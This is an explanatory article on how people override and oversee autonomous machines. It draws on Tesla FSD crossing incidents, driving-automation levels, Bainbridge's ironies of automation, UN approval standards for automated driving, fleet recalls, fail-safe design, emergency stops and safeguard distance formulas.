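# Human override and oversight of autonomous machines that depart from human standards

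## What overriding a machine means and why it is hard

Many machines now steer vehicles, fly aircraft, trade shares or run industrial plant with little continuous human input. People keep a way to step in because these machines sometimes behave in ways a competent person would not. An override is a human action that takes priority over what the machine is doing. Human oversight is the wider arrangement of who watches the machine, who can intervene, and who answers for the result. Psychologists and engineers were studying both in aircraft and process plants decades before self-steering cars went on sale, though most of the evidence now comes from road vehicles.

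In May 2024, Craig Doty, a driver from Ohio, overrode Full Self-Driving (FSD), Tesla software that steers and controls speed while the driver supervises. NBC San Diego's *A Tesla owner says his car's 'self-driving' technology failed* reports that the car held about 60 mph through fog towards a railway crossing with a train already on it. Doty slammed on the brakes, took over the steering and swung off the road. The car missed the train but hit the crossing arm and was beyond repair.

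Three acts can count as an override. Correcting changes what the machine does but leaves it running, as when a driver presses the accelerator because the car is going too slowly. Taking control means the person must perform the whole task. Stopping ends the task. Doty took control because he had no room left to stop. Italo Frigoli, a Tesla owner in Texas, had enough room to stop when his car seemed about to run through the descending arms of a crossing. He told reporters that he braked to a halt a few feet short, according to Israel Hayom (2025).

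Stopping a machine takes less skill than any other override, which is why factory machines have emergency stops, but it helps only where standing still is safe. In *Tesla self-driving function fails at some railroad crossings, drivers warn*, Baio (2025) relays one owner's account of a Tesla that stopped by itself in the middle of the tracks with a train approaching. The driver had to reverse into the barrier to get clear.

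### Arrangements of oversight and the driving levels

Under the strictest arrangement, a person approves each action before the machine takes it. BMW's newer motorway assistant handles lane changes this way, and the driver can approve one with a glance, according to DonanımHaber's *Mercedes’in ardından BMW de Level 3 otonom sürüşten vazgeçiyor*. Nobody could approve every small steering movement like that, so for continuous control a person usually watches and can step in at any moment. Under the loosest arrangement, the person does something else until the machine signals that it needs help.

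The standard scale for cars comes from SAE International, an engineering association, and its levels follow roughly the same division. A chart from SAE International (2021) sets out the person's duties:

- **Level 2, driver assistance.** The car steers and controls speed. The driver must supervise constantly, and must steer, brake or accelerate whenever safety requires it.
- **Level 3, conditional automation.** The car drives itself under limited conditions. The person may look away but must drive when the system requests it.
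- **Level 4, driverless operation.** The car drives itself under limited conditions and never requires anyone to take over.

Under the simpler test in Newly Possible's *Driving Automation Definitions*, a person who is expected to pay attention is still driving. The levels describe features rather than whole cars, so one car can have features at several levels. FSD is Level 2 despite its name. This confusion appears in the police report on Doty's crash, which described the car as being in a fully autonomous mode, even though the officer cited Doty for failing to control it.

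Level 4 vehicles can be built without a manual override. On September 3, 2026, Tesla put a small number of Cybercabs into commercial service in Austin, Texas. NHTSA's *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026), a notice from the US road-safety regulator, states that the vehicles have no permanently attached steering wheel or brake pedal. A passenger who sees a hazard cannot correct the car's driving or take over, so any intervention has to come by other means, such as remote assistance.

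Carmakers are moving away from Level 3 systems. The German ones cost €6,000 to €7,000 and until recently worked only in good weather, at up to 60 km/h, on approved motorways, according to S&P Global's *Why level 2+ is outpacing level 3 autonomous driving* (2026). The manufacturer is also liable while such a system drives. BMW and Mercedes-Benz have both switched to advanced Level 2 systems, which work in far more places and leave responsibility with the driver. According to Auto.cz's *Drive Pilot předběhl dobu, připouští Mercedes-Benz*, Mercedes' technology chief concedes that its Level 3 system came too early, although the company is still developing a successor. More private cars therefore have systems that depend on a person watching all the time.

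Cars also correct people who drift out of lane, doze, or fail to brake. SAE International's magazine, SAE Update (2022), places automatic emergency braking and lane departure warnings at Level 0, because they give only warnings or momentary help while the person drives. SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) adds that a car with any level of automation can have these crash-avoidance features. So even in a car whose steering software the driver can override, the braking system may be able to override the driver.

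### Three ways a machine departs from what a person would do

A machine can go wrong because it has a fault, because it works exactly as designed but meets a case nobody foresaw, or because it follows a rule that someone deliberately set but got wrong. Barry Strauch, a retired US accident investigator, collected cases that fit, or nearly fit, each of these descriptions in *Ironies of Automation: Still Unresolved After All These Years* (2017).

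A fault is the easiest case to picture. In February 2009, the pilots of a Boeing 737 approaching Amsterdam set a speed of 144 knots, but the autothrottle, which adjusts engine power to hold the chosen speed, malfunctioned. The plane's speed fell to 107 knots, too slow to stay in the air, and nine people died in the crash.

In July 2013, a Boeing 777 approached San Francisco too slowly, although nothing on it was broken. One of the pilots had reduced thrust by hand, which switched the autothrottle, as designed, to a mode that no longer controlled airspeed. The crew did not know this could happen, and neither did the airline's managers or instructors, because Boeing had not told its customers. The aircraft hit the edge of the runway about 20 knots below the selected speed, and three people died. Somebody at Boeing presumably understood the mode logic, so the unforeseen part was its combination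 with a crew who did not know about it.

Fog may be producing a similar gap on the road. NHTSA points out that Tesla's FSD relies entirely on cameras, and it has widened an investigation to more than 3.2 million Teslas. According to *Feds Question Using Tesla FSD in Fog or Sun Glare*, the agency has seen evidence that the software can fail to detect poor visibility and to warn the driver.

Strauch's closest case to a wrongly set rule is an accident on a cruise ship. The captain and his deputy set the navigation system for a sea state that did not match the actual conditions. When the ship began to wander and alarms signalled that it had reached its turn limit, they raised the limit to quiet the alarms, which allowed the rudder to swing further. Then they left the bridge. The second mate, who did not know the settings, found the ship turning harder and harder. As operators learn to do, he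 switched the system off and steered by hand. His corrections made the swings worse until the ship heeled 24 degrees, injuring 298 of the 4,454 people aboard. The officers chose their settings on purpose but did not understand them, so they misjudged the rule rather than setting it cynically.

These distinctions matter to whoever has to intervene. A fault often leaves a trace the machine can check for, such as conflicting sensor readings. A design used in a situation it doesn't suit may leave no trace, since every component reads normal. A wrong rule may also leave no trace, and restarting the machine doesn't remove it. Every vehicle in a fleet that runs the same rule will misbehave in the same way.

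### The time condition

An override has to finish before it is too late. Four intervals must fit inside the time budget, which runs from the first sign of trouble to the moment when harm can no longer be avoided:

$$t_{\text{notice}} + t_{\text{decide}} + t_{\text{act}} + t_{\text{machine}} < T_{\text{budget}}$$

Doty's dashcam showed the crossing's flashing lights and the moving boxcars at least five seconds before the crash. At 60 mph a car covers 26.8 metres a second, or about 134 metres in five seconds. If hard braking slows it by 7 metres per second every second, a fair figure for a dry road, it needs 51 metres to stop, so hard braking has to begin within the first 83 metres. That leaves the driver about 3.1 seconds to react and brake, rather than five.

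An alert driver might take one second to notice, half a second to decide, and half a second to reach the pedal, and the brakes might take another 0.3 seconds to respond. These are round numbers for illustration, and measured takeover times vary a great deal. The total is 2.3 seconds, and the car stops with about 20 metres to spare. If doubt delays the driver by another 1.5 seconds, the total rises to 3.8 seconds and the car reaches the train at about 37 mph. On a damp road, with braking at 5 metres per second squared, the time available before the car must start slowing shrinks to 2.3 seconds, so even the alert driver has no margin.

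The doubt is hard to remove because it comes with supervising. Someone driving by hand brakes on seeing the lights, but a supervisor also has to work out whether the car is going to brake, which is unclear until the point where it normally would have. Doty said he was thinking, "there's no way it doesn't see the train."

Sometimes the machine creates the hazard, and the driver's time to respond begins only when it moves. NHTSA opened an investigation, *Traffic safety violations while Full Self Driving ("FSD") is engaged* (2025), on the basis of 58 incidents, including 14 crashes and 23 injuries. Some of the cars had reportedly stopped at a red light and then driven into the junction, and others had changed lanes into oncoming traffic with little notice. The regulator is asking whether drivers had enough time to respond. These are complaints and crash reports rather than findings, but Ott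 (2026), in *Tesla granted more time in US investigation into its self-driving tech*, notes that many of the drivers said the car gave no warning. Electrek (2026) covered another case, in which an owner said his Tesla had pushed through a crossing to the far side of the tracks before he braked, so his override worked mechanically but came too late to keep the car off the tracks.

### Bainbridge's argument

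*Ironies of Automation* (1983), by the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, is the classic account of why people do this job badly. It draws mainly on process plants, with some examples from the cockpit. Bainbridge starts with a designer who regards the human operator as unreliable and automates as much of the job as possible. The operator then has to do the tasks the designer could not work out how to automate and watch over the rest.

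The first problem is keeping watch over the machine. Vigilance experiments going back to 1950 had shown that even highly motivated people cannot keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a source where very little happens. Requiring operators to keep a log does not solve this, since people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. A deeper problem arises if the computer was installed because it decides faster and on more information than a person can. The operator then cannot check its decisions as they happen, and can judge only whether the results look acceptable.

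Operators also lose skill when they stop practising. Bainbridge notes that an experienced operator changes a process with a few smooth actions, while an inexperienced one overshoots and oscillates around the target. Fine timing deteriorates first, so a formerly experienced operator who has spent months monitoring may now be an inexperienced one. Operators also lose their knowledge of how the plant behaves and their sense of what it is currently doing, which manual operators used to build up by arriving 15 to 30 minutes before their shift. The second mate on the cruise ship had no sense of what the ship was currently doing, and his steering produced the oscillation Bainbridge had described.

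Finally, the operator gets the hardest cases, because the automation handles the easy ones. A manual takeover usually means that something is already wrong and needs unusual action. At that moment the operator needs more skill and less workload than average, but is likely to have the reverse. Good automation can make this worse by hiding the trouble as it develops. Strauch describes a Boeing 747 that lost power in one engine at 41,000 feet. The autopilot compensated with larger and larger inputs until it could compensate no further and disengaged. The aircraft went into a spiralling dive, and the crew recovered only just in time. Bainbridge advised that automatic systems should fail obviously.

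Her remedies depend on how quickly a failure unfolds. Where shutting down is simple and cheap, the machine should shut itself down. Where the process can wait several minutes, a person can work out what is happening. In between, heavily practised responses can give the person more time. For failures that unfold within a few seconds, the response must be automatic and reliable, and if that is impossible and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, the system should not be built. By that test, a car at 60 mph belongs with the fast failures, yet Level 2 automation relies on a human to respond within those seconds.

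### What later work found

Strauch reviewed Bainbridge's argument 34 years later and judged the ironies unresolved. His best evidence is that airline crews made the same mistake in 1984, 2009 and 2013. They handed speed control to an autothrottle and failed to notice that it was not holding the speed they had chosen, even though the industry circulates its accident reports worldwide. Bainbridge had recommended that operators practise manual control, but Strauch found that the airline in the 2013 crash discouraged even occasional manual flying. *Ironies of artificial intelligence* (2023) extends the list to AI, adding among other things that people struggle to understand AI systems and recognize their limits.

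But Strauch also reports that accidents have become rarer. The United States commonly had two or three major airline accidents a year around 1983, and when he wrote, its last fatal airliner crash had been in 2013. He partly credits systems that warn pilots of terrain and other aircraft. So the ironies describe how automated systems fail, but they do not show that automation made flying more dangerous. Accident reports also over-represent bad overrides, because investigators rarely examine cases where a driver brakes in time, as Frigoli did.

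Monitoring is hard partly because of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output or actions even against other evidence. The 1984 crew relied on an autothrottle with a recent history of malfunctions and touched down 30 knots too fast. Doty had driven about 20,000 miles with FSD, and the previous November it had failed to slow for another train. He attributed that failure to the crossing coming just after a bend. "You do get complacent that it knows what it's doing," he said. Each uneventful mile was fair evidence that the software worked, which makes the bias hard to train away.

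Advocates of fuller automation argue that if a machine is reliable enough, a person who steps in will usually make things worse. Some evidence supports this. When an oil pipeline ruptured in Michigan in 2010, alarms sounded in the control centre almost at once. The operators explained them away for over 17 hours and twice restarted the pumps, pushing more oil out through the break. Bainbridge cites an older finding that people left a computer to its work when they had little to do and overrode it much more when they were busy. She also cites a simulator study in which an autopilot improved performance in a complex cockpit but not on a single simple task. Together, these two findings suggest that people may override a machine most when its help is most useful.

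Whether human override reduces harm depends partly on how reliable the machine already is. Suppose a hypothetical machine errs once in 10,000 situations, and its supervisor catches nine errors in ten but also intervenes needlessly once in every 1,000 situations. Over 10,000 situations, the supervisor would make an average of 0.9 rescues and about ten needless interventions. Override would then reduce harm overall only if a needless intervention did, on average, less than about an eleventh of the harm that a rescue prevents. If the machine were ten times more reliable and the supervisor stayed the same, that threshold would fall to less than a hundredth.

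The harm done by a needless intervention depends on the kind of intervention. Braking for a crossing that the car would have handled anyway usually delays the trip by a few seconds, while seizing the helm of a ship at speed can injure hundreds of people. The reply is therefore a much stronger argument against taking control than against stopping, at least where stopping is safe. *The ironies of human factors* (2025) raises a different objection to the reply, which is that engineers treat variation in how people perform as a liability to eliminate, even though training, procedures and automation all depend on people adapting when the plan does not fit. A supervisor who always followed the machine's judgment would make no needless interventions, but would also have failed to brake for the train.

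## Setting the standard of behaviour and noticing departures from it

Doty braked because he knew roughly how a competent driver would have approached that crossing. A rough idea is enough when a train is in the way, but regulators have to approve cars, order recalls, and decide whether a car's odd behaviour was wrong. They need a written standard for this, and the same driving can meet one standard but not another.

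### Three candidate standards

For example, from October 2020, test versions of Tesla's FSD could roll through an all-way stop at up to 5.6 mph. According to Tesla's later recall report to NHTSA, the car had to detect no moving vehicles, pedestrians or cyclists nearby, visibility had to be good enough, and every road into the junction needed a speed limit of 30 mph or less. Traffic law forbids rolling stops, but many drivers make them anyway, so a car held to average behaviour would pass. A careful driver stops, because the pause gives a second chance to see someone the first look missed. Tesla's conditions gave no such protection, since they relied on the same detection that might have failed.

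The letter of the law is an attractive standard because it is public, it already binds everyone else on the road, and a police officer can apply it. *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023), which covers Level 3 systems that keep a car in its lane on motorway-type roads, requires them to comply with the traffic rules of the country they are in. But the law leaves out much of what makes driving good, such as how early to slow for a hazard, and some of it calls for judgement. FHWA, the US highway agency, notes that driving also follows local custom, including implicit negotiation between drivers. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), which represents carmakers, says that American traffic rules vary by state and town, and that nobody has a practical way to maintain separate software for each jurisdiction.

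The UN rules on driver assistance, published on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, acknowledge that these systems may be unable to follow every national rule, and treat the driver's continued involvement as compensation. A Level 2 car can therefore be sold even though it is expected to break some rules, and the law relies on the driver to notice and override it. Bainbridge's evidence on vigilance suggests that this is demanding for the driver.

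A careful driver sometimes breaks the letter of the law. If a broken-down lorry blocks the lane beside a solid line, she waits for a gap and crosses the line slowly, and in some places the law itself makes that exception. Regulation 157 allows two departures of this kind. The car may leave its lane to open a corridor for emergency vehicles, where national rules or common practice among road users require it. It may also move partly into the next lane to pass an obstacle, provided that it cannot change lanes normally and that the manoeuvre does not increase the risk to anyone. Keeping to the lane would obstruct an ambulance in the first case and strand the traffic behind in the second, and in both the car departs from the rule only as far as it needs to. Common practice is not a sufficient excuse by itself. Rolling stops are common too, but they are wrong because obeying the rule takes only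 a few seconds and breaking it removes a protection for other people.

The average driver is easier to measure. The British Department for Transport's *Automated Vehicles* (2026), a consultation on safety principles, cites Waymo's finding of 85% fewer serious-injury crashes over 56.7 million driverless miles. But the average includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones, so a car can beat it and still do things that no sober driver would.

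Crash statistics also arrive too late to help with approval. If human drivers have roughly one fatal crash per 100 million miles, a new system that was only as safe would have about a 5% chance of driving 300 million miles without one. A new system would therefore have to drive about that far without a fatal crash before anyone could be 95% confident that it was safer than human drivers. The department did not set a numerical target, partly because early deployments in Britain will be too small to produce statistically significant results.

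The remaining option is the competent and careful human driver, which the department proposes as the minimum standard for Britain. It regards this standard as higher than that of the average driver, since a competent and careful driver is never impaired or distracted. It decided against anything higher partly because nobody could define "higher". Its call for evidence did not produce a clear definition of careful and competent driving either, only lists of behaviours such as anticipating hazards and avoiding harsh braking.

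### What the UN rules ask a manufacturer to prove

On 24 June 2026, the UN's vehicle-regulation forum adopted this standard for systems that perform the whole driving task, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). The standard has two parallel texts: UN Regulation 185, for countries that recognise each other's vehicle approvals, and Global Technical Regulation 26, for a group that includes the United States, where manufacturers certify their own vehicles.

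On 30 July, the United Nations (2026) issued a treaty notice giving countries six months to object to Regulation 185. Unless more than a fifth of them do, it will take effect around the end of January 2027. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* had expected the rules to take effect in about a month. The global regulation becomes law only in countries that write it into their own rules. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a law firm's analysis of the draft, predicted that the United States almost certainly would not do so.

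A manufacturer has to show that its system is free from unreasonable risk and at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver. It does this with a safety case, a structured set of claims, arguments and evidence. If one claim is that the car yields to pedestrians at night, for example, the manufacturer must argue that it has identified the ways this could fail, and support the argument with simulations, track tests and drives on real roads. It must also show that the simulations are credible, and state the limits within which the system is designed to operate, including road types, speed limits, weather and lighting. The company also needs an audited system for managing safety, and must monitor its vehicles after sale.

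The rules lack numerical standards for driving. Sidley found that the draft contained only qualitative requirements, such as that the driving "shall not cause a collision". UN session notes in GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* describe both texts as relying more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring than on strict pass/fail tests. There is a decent argument for this approach, since a fixed test covers only the situations its designers thought of, and a manufacturer can tune a car to pass it. A safety case also has to cover the situations that the test leaves out.

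The objection is that nobody can check a comparison whose baseline is undefined. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation says the phrase "competent and careful human driver" lacks objective measurement criteria, and wants performance measures for specific scenarios instead. In comments on draft EU rules, ETSC, a European road-safety group, said regulators should set the acceptable level of safety and leave manufacturers to demonstrate that they meet it. Carmakers and safety campaigners often disagree about what regulators should do, but here both want a defined standard.

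Draft UN guidance mostly leaves the manufacturer to define the standard of behaviour. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* says a company should explain how it determined and applied the standard, and does not presume that any one approach is better. The company might compare its system with a modelled reference driver or check it against a list of behaviours. The Dutch vehicle authority is considering a more concrete standard for lane-keeping systems, based on a driver good enough to enter training as a driving examiner. GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document* (2026) reports that the UN forum may adopt the guidance in March 2027. Regulation 185 could therefore be in force for a month or two before its main phrase has an official interpretation.

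### Turning the careful driver into a number

Regulation 157 defines a competent and careful driver more exactly. An annex contains two mathematical models of such a driver, which authorities can use as guidance on whether a human could have prevented a crash. If the modelled driver avoids the collision, the automated car should too.

The first model handles a cut-in, where another car moves into the lane just ahead, in a fixed sequence:

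1. The modelled driver notices nothing until the other car's centre is more than 0.375 metres from the middle of its own lane, since cars normally wander that much.
2. The driver takes 0.4 seconds to judge the risk.
3. Another 0.75 seconds pass before braking begins.
4. Braking builds up over 0.6 seconds to 0.774 g, or about 7.6 metres per second squared, and stays there.

The driver brakes only if the cars would otherwise collide within two seconds, and never steers.

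Suppose an automated car is travelling at 100 km/h and a car doing 60 km/h starts to move into its lane. The closing speed $v$ is 11.1 metres per second. If the slower car holds its speed, and $a$ is full braking, the modelled driver needs a gap of at least

$$d = 1.15v + (0.6v - 0.06a) + \frac{(v - 0.3a)^2}{2a}$$

The three terms are, in order, how much the gap closes during the two delays, while braking builds up, and under full braking. They come to 12.8, 6.2 and 5.1 metres, or about 24 metres in all, so more than half of the distance closes before the brakes take effect. If the slower car leaves its normal wandering zone 30 metres ahead, the modelled driver avoids it with about 6 metres to spare, so the crash counts as preventable. If it does so 20 metres ahead, the modelled driver hits it at a closing speed of about 28 km/h, so the crash counts as unpreventable.

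The regulation also has a direct rule for cut-ins, which starts the clock later, when the other car's front wheel is 0.3 metres over the lane marking. If the other car's sideways movement has been visible for at least 0.72 seconds by then, the system must avoid a collision whenever the time to collision exceeds

$$\frac{v}{2 \times 6} + 0.35 \text{ seconds}$$

This allows for braking at 6 metres per second squared after a delay of 0.35 seconds, less than a third of the human's 1.15 seconds. In the example, the result is 1.28 seconds, or a gap of about 14 metres.

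How this compares with the modelled human driver depends on how quickly the other car moves over. If the lanes are 3.5 metres wide and the other car is 1.8 metres wide and drifts sideways at 1 metre per second, the modelled driver needs a gap of 15.5 metres when the direct rule's timing starts. At 1.5 metres per second, the driver needs 18.4 metres because the fixed delays take up more of the manoeuvre. As the annex acknowledges, the machine therefore has to handle some cut-ins that, according to the model, a human could not.

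The fixed delays look like a flaw in the model. Olleja, Markkula and Bärgman (2024), in *Validation of human benchmark models for Automated Driving System approval*, reconstructed 38 near-crashes in which American drivers had braked for a car cutting in. They removed the human's braking from each one and let the models respond instead. The first model never braked in four of the events, none of which ended in a crash. In the other 34, it usually braked later than the human had, by a median of half a second. It crashed in three of these, all with the other car moving sideways relatively fast.

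The regulation's second model assumes a driver who anticipates trouble and brakes in proportion to the risk. It avoided every crash, but it braked a median of 0.7 seconds earlier than the humans. In five events it braked more than two seconds earlier, and it once braked for a car two lanes away.

The comparison is biased because it includes only events in which the human avoided a crash. The researchers think the effect is small, since only three of the 685 events they started from were crashes. They also note that two-thirds of the drivers were under 35, which does not suggest an unusually careful group, so a model of a careful driver should have braked earlier than they did. An approval test based on a model that brakes too late excuses crashes that people avoid, while one based on a model that brakes at every slight movement in the next lane may require a machine to avoid crashes that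 no human could.

### How departures come to light

The first warning may come from the car. Regulation 157 requires the system to check continuously for failures and to confirm its own performance, for instance by detecting an object at least as far away as its declared range after each start. When the system reaches its boundaries, it prompts the driver to take over. These checks can catch a broken or blinded sensor, but a car cannot respond to a boundary it does not recognise, as NHTSA's evidence about FSD in fog suggests. ETSC has questioned how the draft EU rules would verify that a system recognises its boundaries.

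Monitoring after sale should catch some of what the car itself fails to detect. The UN rules require manufacturers to report critical and significant occurrences, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA Adopts Draft Global Regulation on Automated Driving Systems* (2026). In the draft, the triggers for a report included an injury needing medical attention and damage that required a tow. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation objected that these would cover trivial events, such as someone buying a bandage at a pharmacy. They may, but they also miss a car that runs a red light at an empty junction without injuring anyone or needing a tow. AAMVA (2026), which represents American vehicle-licensing authorities, wants a central record of how often automated vehicles break traffic laws.

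An emergency stop can also hide a problem. In April 2026, SAE International pointed out in a proposal listed in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) that the draft did not require a report when a vehicle completed its emergency stop in an unsafe place or when the stop caused a conflict with other traffic. A car that stopped on a railway crossing could therefore count as having stopped successfully.

The public and the police see departures that cause no crash. Cameras on school buses in Austin, for instance, recorded Waymo cars illegally passing the buses. Tesla drivers' complaints supplied much of the evidence for NHTSA's inquiry into traffic violations under FSD, and several of the incidents happened at a single junction in Joppa, Maryland. When incidents cluster in one place, investigators can return there and try to reproduce the failure. NHTSA worked on this with the state police, and Tesla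 made a change for that junction.

But people report what frightened them, so a driver who brakes early and thinks no more about it files no complaint. A bystander may not know that software was driving. Complaints alone also can't show how often the cars fail. NHTSA initially listed 58 incidents among about 2.9 million cars, and nobody outside Tesla could say how many red lights those cars had handled correctly.

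### Correcting a whole fleet

A driver who brakes corrects one car on one occasion, but a fault in a rule that every car runs has to be fixed by changing the rule. In the United States, this is usually done through a recall, in which the manufacturer reports a safety defect to NHTSA and fixes it for free, often with a software update that doesn't require a visit to a garage.

NHTSA met Tesla twice in January 2022 about its cars' rolling stops, and Tesla agreed to a recall the day after the second meeting. The recall covered 53,822 cars, and an update switched the function off. Tesla said it knew of no crashes or injuries. The correction took weeks once the regulator had objected, but by then the function had been on the road for about 15 months. It was also unusually easy to remove, because Tesla had written the rule on purpose and could say exactly what it did.

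The inquiry that NHTSA opened in October 2025 is harder, because presumably nobody at Tesla told the software to run red lights. By December the regulator had counted at least 80 violations, up from 58, and had sent Tesla a long request for data. Tesla said it had more than 8,000 records to review by hand, so it evidently had the data without knowing which parts showed a violation. In January, NHTSA extended Tesla's deadline to 23 February 2026.

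Whether the driver or the car is at fault depends largely on NHTSA's question of whether drivers had enough warning and time to respond. If a driver could see the car creep forward at a red light and had time to brake, Tesla can argue that supervision was working as intended and the driver failed at it. But even an attentive driver could not have compensated if the car moved off without warning into crossing traffic, and in that case the defect lies in the car.

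An authority can also act before anyone has found the cause of a problem. On 11 November 2026, California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways after several entered a stretch closed for construction and one tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo then paused driverless freeway rides across the country, for the second time that year. Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (November 2026) reports that, according to the company, nobody was hurt and nothing was hit. The cars kept operating in cities, where they give more than half a million rides a week. In effect, the state narrowed the fleet's system boundaries by removing one type of road.

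The same article gives Waymo's latest safety figures, which show 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers over more than 270 million driverless miles. Yet some of its cars did what hardly any careful driver would do. The crash figures are the best argument against a broad ban. If Waymo's advantage holds on freeways, passengers who go back to driving themselves there will have more crashes. But a car that tries to drive around a police block may do it again at the next one, where workers or a wreck could be on the other side. A short freeway ban seems reasonable while the company looks for the cause, though the case for it weakens the longer the search takes. A recall does not guarantee a quick repair. Waymo issued two safety recalls on a single day that month, and Carscoops reported that one of them still had no fix.

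## Choosing a safe state and building the stop control

Keeping Waymo's cars off freeways was a simple correction, because a car that never enters a freeway cannot drive oddly on one. A car that is already on a freeway when something breaks has no option that safe. If it stops in its lane, the traffic behind may hit it, and if it keeps going, it is driving with a broken part. Its designers have to choose between these in advance, because the person who could decide may respond late or not at all. They face the same choice when they build a stop control, because pressing it has to put the machine into a particular state.

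### Fail-safe and fail-operational design

A machine's safe state is the condition it should reach when something goes wrong. A good safe state does little harm, and the machine can enter it and stay in it without the part that failed.

The safe state for a metal-stamping press is standing still. In a common design, compressed air engages the clutch that drives the ram, and springs apply the brake whenever the air pressure drops. A burst hose, a power cut or a push on the stop button therefore stops the ram. Current flows through the button while the press runs, so a broken wire also stops the press. This is fail-safe design, in which a fault leads to the safe state without anyone acting. A loose wire will sometimes stop a healthy press, but the only loss is a little production. The press is a good fit for Bainbridge's advice that a machine should shut itself down where doing so is simple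 and cheap.

A car on a motorway can stop safely on the hard shoulder but not in the fast lane. It therefore has to be fail-operational, meaning that it keeps working after a fault, at least until it is out of the way of traffic. A driverless car needs a second means of steering and braking and a second power supply. Without them, a fault may leave it unable to carry out its minimal risk manoeuvre, the stop or pull-over it makes by itself. A Level 2 car can do without much of this equipment because its driver can take over. An aircraft may have to keep working for hours after a fault because it cannot stop safely until it reaches a runway.

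The time needed to reach safety largely determines how much spare equipment a machine needs. Suppose that each of two steering systems fails on average once in 100,000 hours, independently of the other. Once one has failed, the chance of losing the other before the machine reaches safety is roughly

$$P \approx \lambda t$$

where $\lambda$ is the failure rate and $t$ is the time still needed. For a car that needs one minute to reach the roadside, this is about 1 in 6 million. For an aircraft three hours from an airport, it is about 1 in 33,000, or 180 times higher. The aircraft's designers therefore need more spares, more reliable ones, or both. The sum also assumes that the systems fail for unrelated reasons. If both run the same software, one bug can disable both at once, and the spare is worth nothing.

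Designers also have to choose what a machine does when nobody acts. A hold-to-run control, such as a pedal, lets a machine move only while someone presses it, so the machine stops if the worker faints or walks away. On the Michigan pipeline, by contrast, an alarm did not lock out the pumps, so the operators were able to restart them.

### Three ways to stop a machine

The international standard for the electrical equipment of machines, IEC 60204-1, sorts stops by what happens to the power. Schneider Electric, a maker of industrial controls, gives the three categories:

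- Category 0 cuts power to the motors immediately. The machine comes to rest in whatever way its brakes and friction allow.
- Category 1 keeps the power on while the motors bring the machine to a controlled stop, then cuts it.
- Category 2 also brings the machine to a controlled stop, but leaves the power on.

The difference between a Category 0 and a Category 1 stop matters when a robot arm is working in a tight space. According to Universal Robots' *Glossary*, which covers one of the company's arms, every joint brakes as fast as it can in a Category 0 stop, and the arm may leave its programmed path. An arm reaching through the window opening of a car body could then hit the frame. In a Category 1 stop, the arm stays on its path as it slows, but this requires the controller to be working properly. The company therefore uses Category 0 when the fault is in the safety controls.

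Cutting the power is not always the fastest way to stop a machine. A heavy grinding wheel with no mechanical brake can spin for a long time after its motor loses power, whereas a powered motor can slow it down. Schneider Electric's *Definitions* warns people to stay out of the area while a machine coasts to a stop. A Category 2 stop leaves the power on, so it suits a robot that is waiting for its next part and needs to restart at once, but a controller error could still move the robot.

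IEC (2026), the international body for electrical standards, lists the 2016 edition with its 2021 amendment as the current text. A seventh edition is still in draft and was ready for its next draft stage in February 2026, according to IEC's *Safety of machinery*.

### The emergency stop

*Safety of machinery* (ISO 13850, 2015) requires an emergency stop to be Category 0 or Category 1, so it always ends with the power to the moving parts off. A single human action must trigger the stop, so people need a button within reach, or perhaps a rope on a long machine. The stop must work at all times and in every operating mode, and it must take priority over every other command. ISO has had the standard under periodic review since October 2025.

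After someone presses the stop button, the stop stays in force until a person deliberately resets it, and the reset must not restart the machine. Suppose a worker presses the button because a colleague's sleeve has caught in a conveyor. Someone at the far end sees only that the line has stopped and presses start, but the conveyor doesn't move because the stop button is still latched. Releasing the button doesn't restart the conveyor either. Someone must give a separate start command, which gives people time to check that the colleague is clear.

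ISO also requires that people be able to press the emergency stop without first thinking through the consequences. This removes the doubt that can use up a driver's time budget at a railway crossing. A factory worker who is unsure whether a robot has gone wrong can press first and find out afterwards, because the designer has already worked out what the stop will do. A driver on a motorway has no such control, because whether to brake hard depends on what is behind, and the driver has to judge that in the moment. The standard therefore excludes machines for which an emergency stop would not reduce the risk.

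The stop takes priority over everything else, but it may need to leave some equipment on. It must not interfere with fire suppression or with freeing someone who is trapped. A magnetic chuck, which grips a piece of metal while a machine cuts it, may need to keep its power, or the workpiece could fly off while it is still spinning. On a large site, the designer also has to decide how much each button stops. Normally it stops the whole machine, but ISO allows smaller zones where stopping all the linked machines would create new hazards, provided that people can tell which button covers which zone.

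ISO does not let manufacturers use an emergency stop as a substitute for guards. The stop works only if somebody notices the danger and reaches the button. Until then, a person walking towards a robot gets 1.6 metres closer every second.

### How a slow stop uses up space

Factories therefore often let a sensor do the noticing. A light curtain, for example, is a set of beams that stops the robot when someone breaks one. It has to stand far enough from the robot that the arm is still by the time the person gets there. For years engineers calculated this distance as $S = K \times T + C$, where $C$ was an allowance for how far a hand could get past the sensor before it reacted. The edition that came into force in November 2024 splits the allowance in two. Pilz's *Safety standard EN ISO 13855 for the positioning of safeguards*, from a maker of safety equipment, gives the current formula:

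$$S = (K \times T) + D_{DS} + Z$$

Here $K$ is the person's approach speed, and $T$ is the time from when the sensor detects them to when the dangerous movement stops. $D_{DS}$ allows for reaching past the sensor, and $Z$ allows for effects such as measurement error and brakes that weaken with use.

At a walking speed of 1,600 mm per second and a total stopping time of 0.5 seconds, the light curtain must stand 800 mm away, plus the two allowances. Every extra tenth of a second adds 160 mm. The cost in floor space rises faster than that, because the sensors have to move outwards on every side. If a robot sweeps an area two metres square and has light curtains all round, the figures before allowances are:

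| Total stopping time | Distance to the light curtain | Floor area of the cell |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 s | 480 mm | 8.8 m² |
| 0.5 s | 800 mm | 13.0 m² |
| 1.0 s | 1,600 mm | 27.0 m² |

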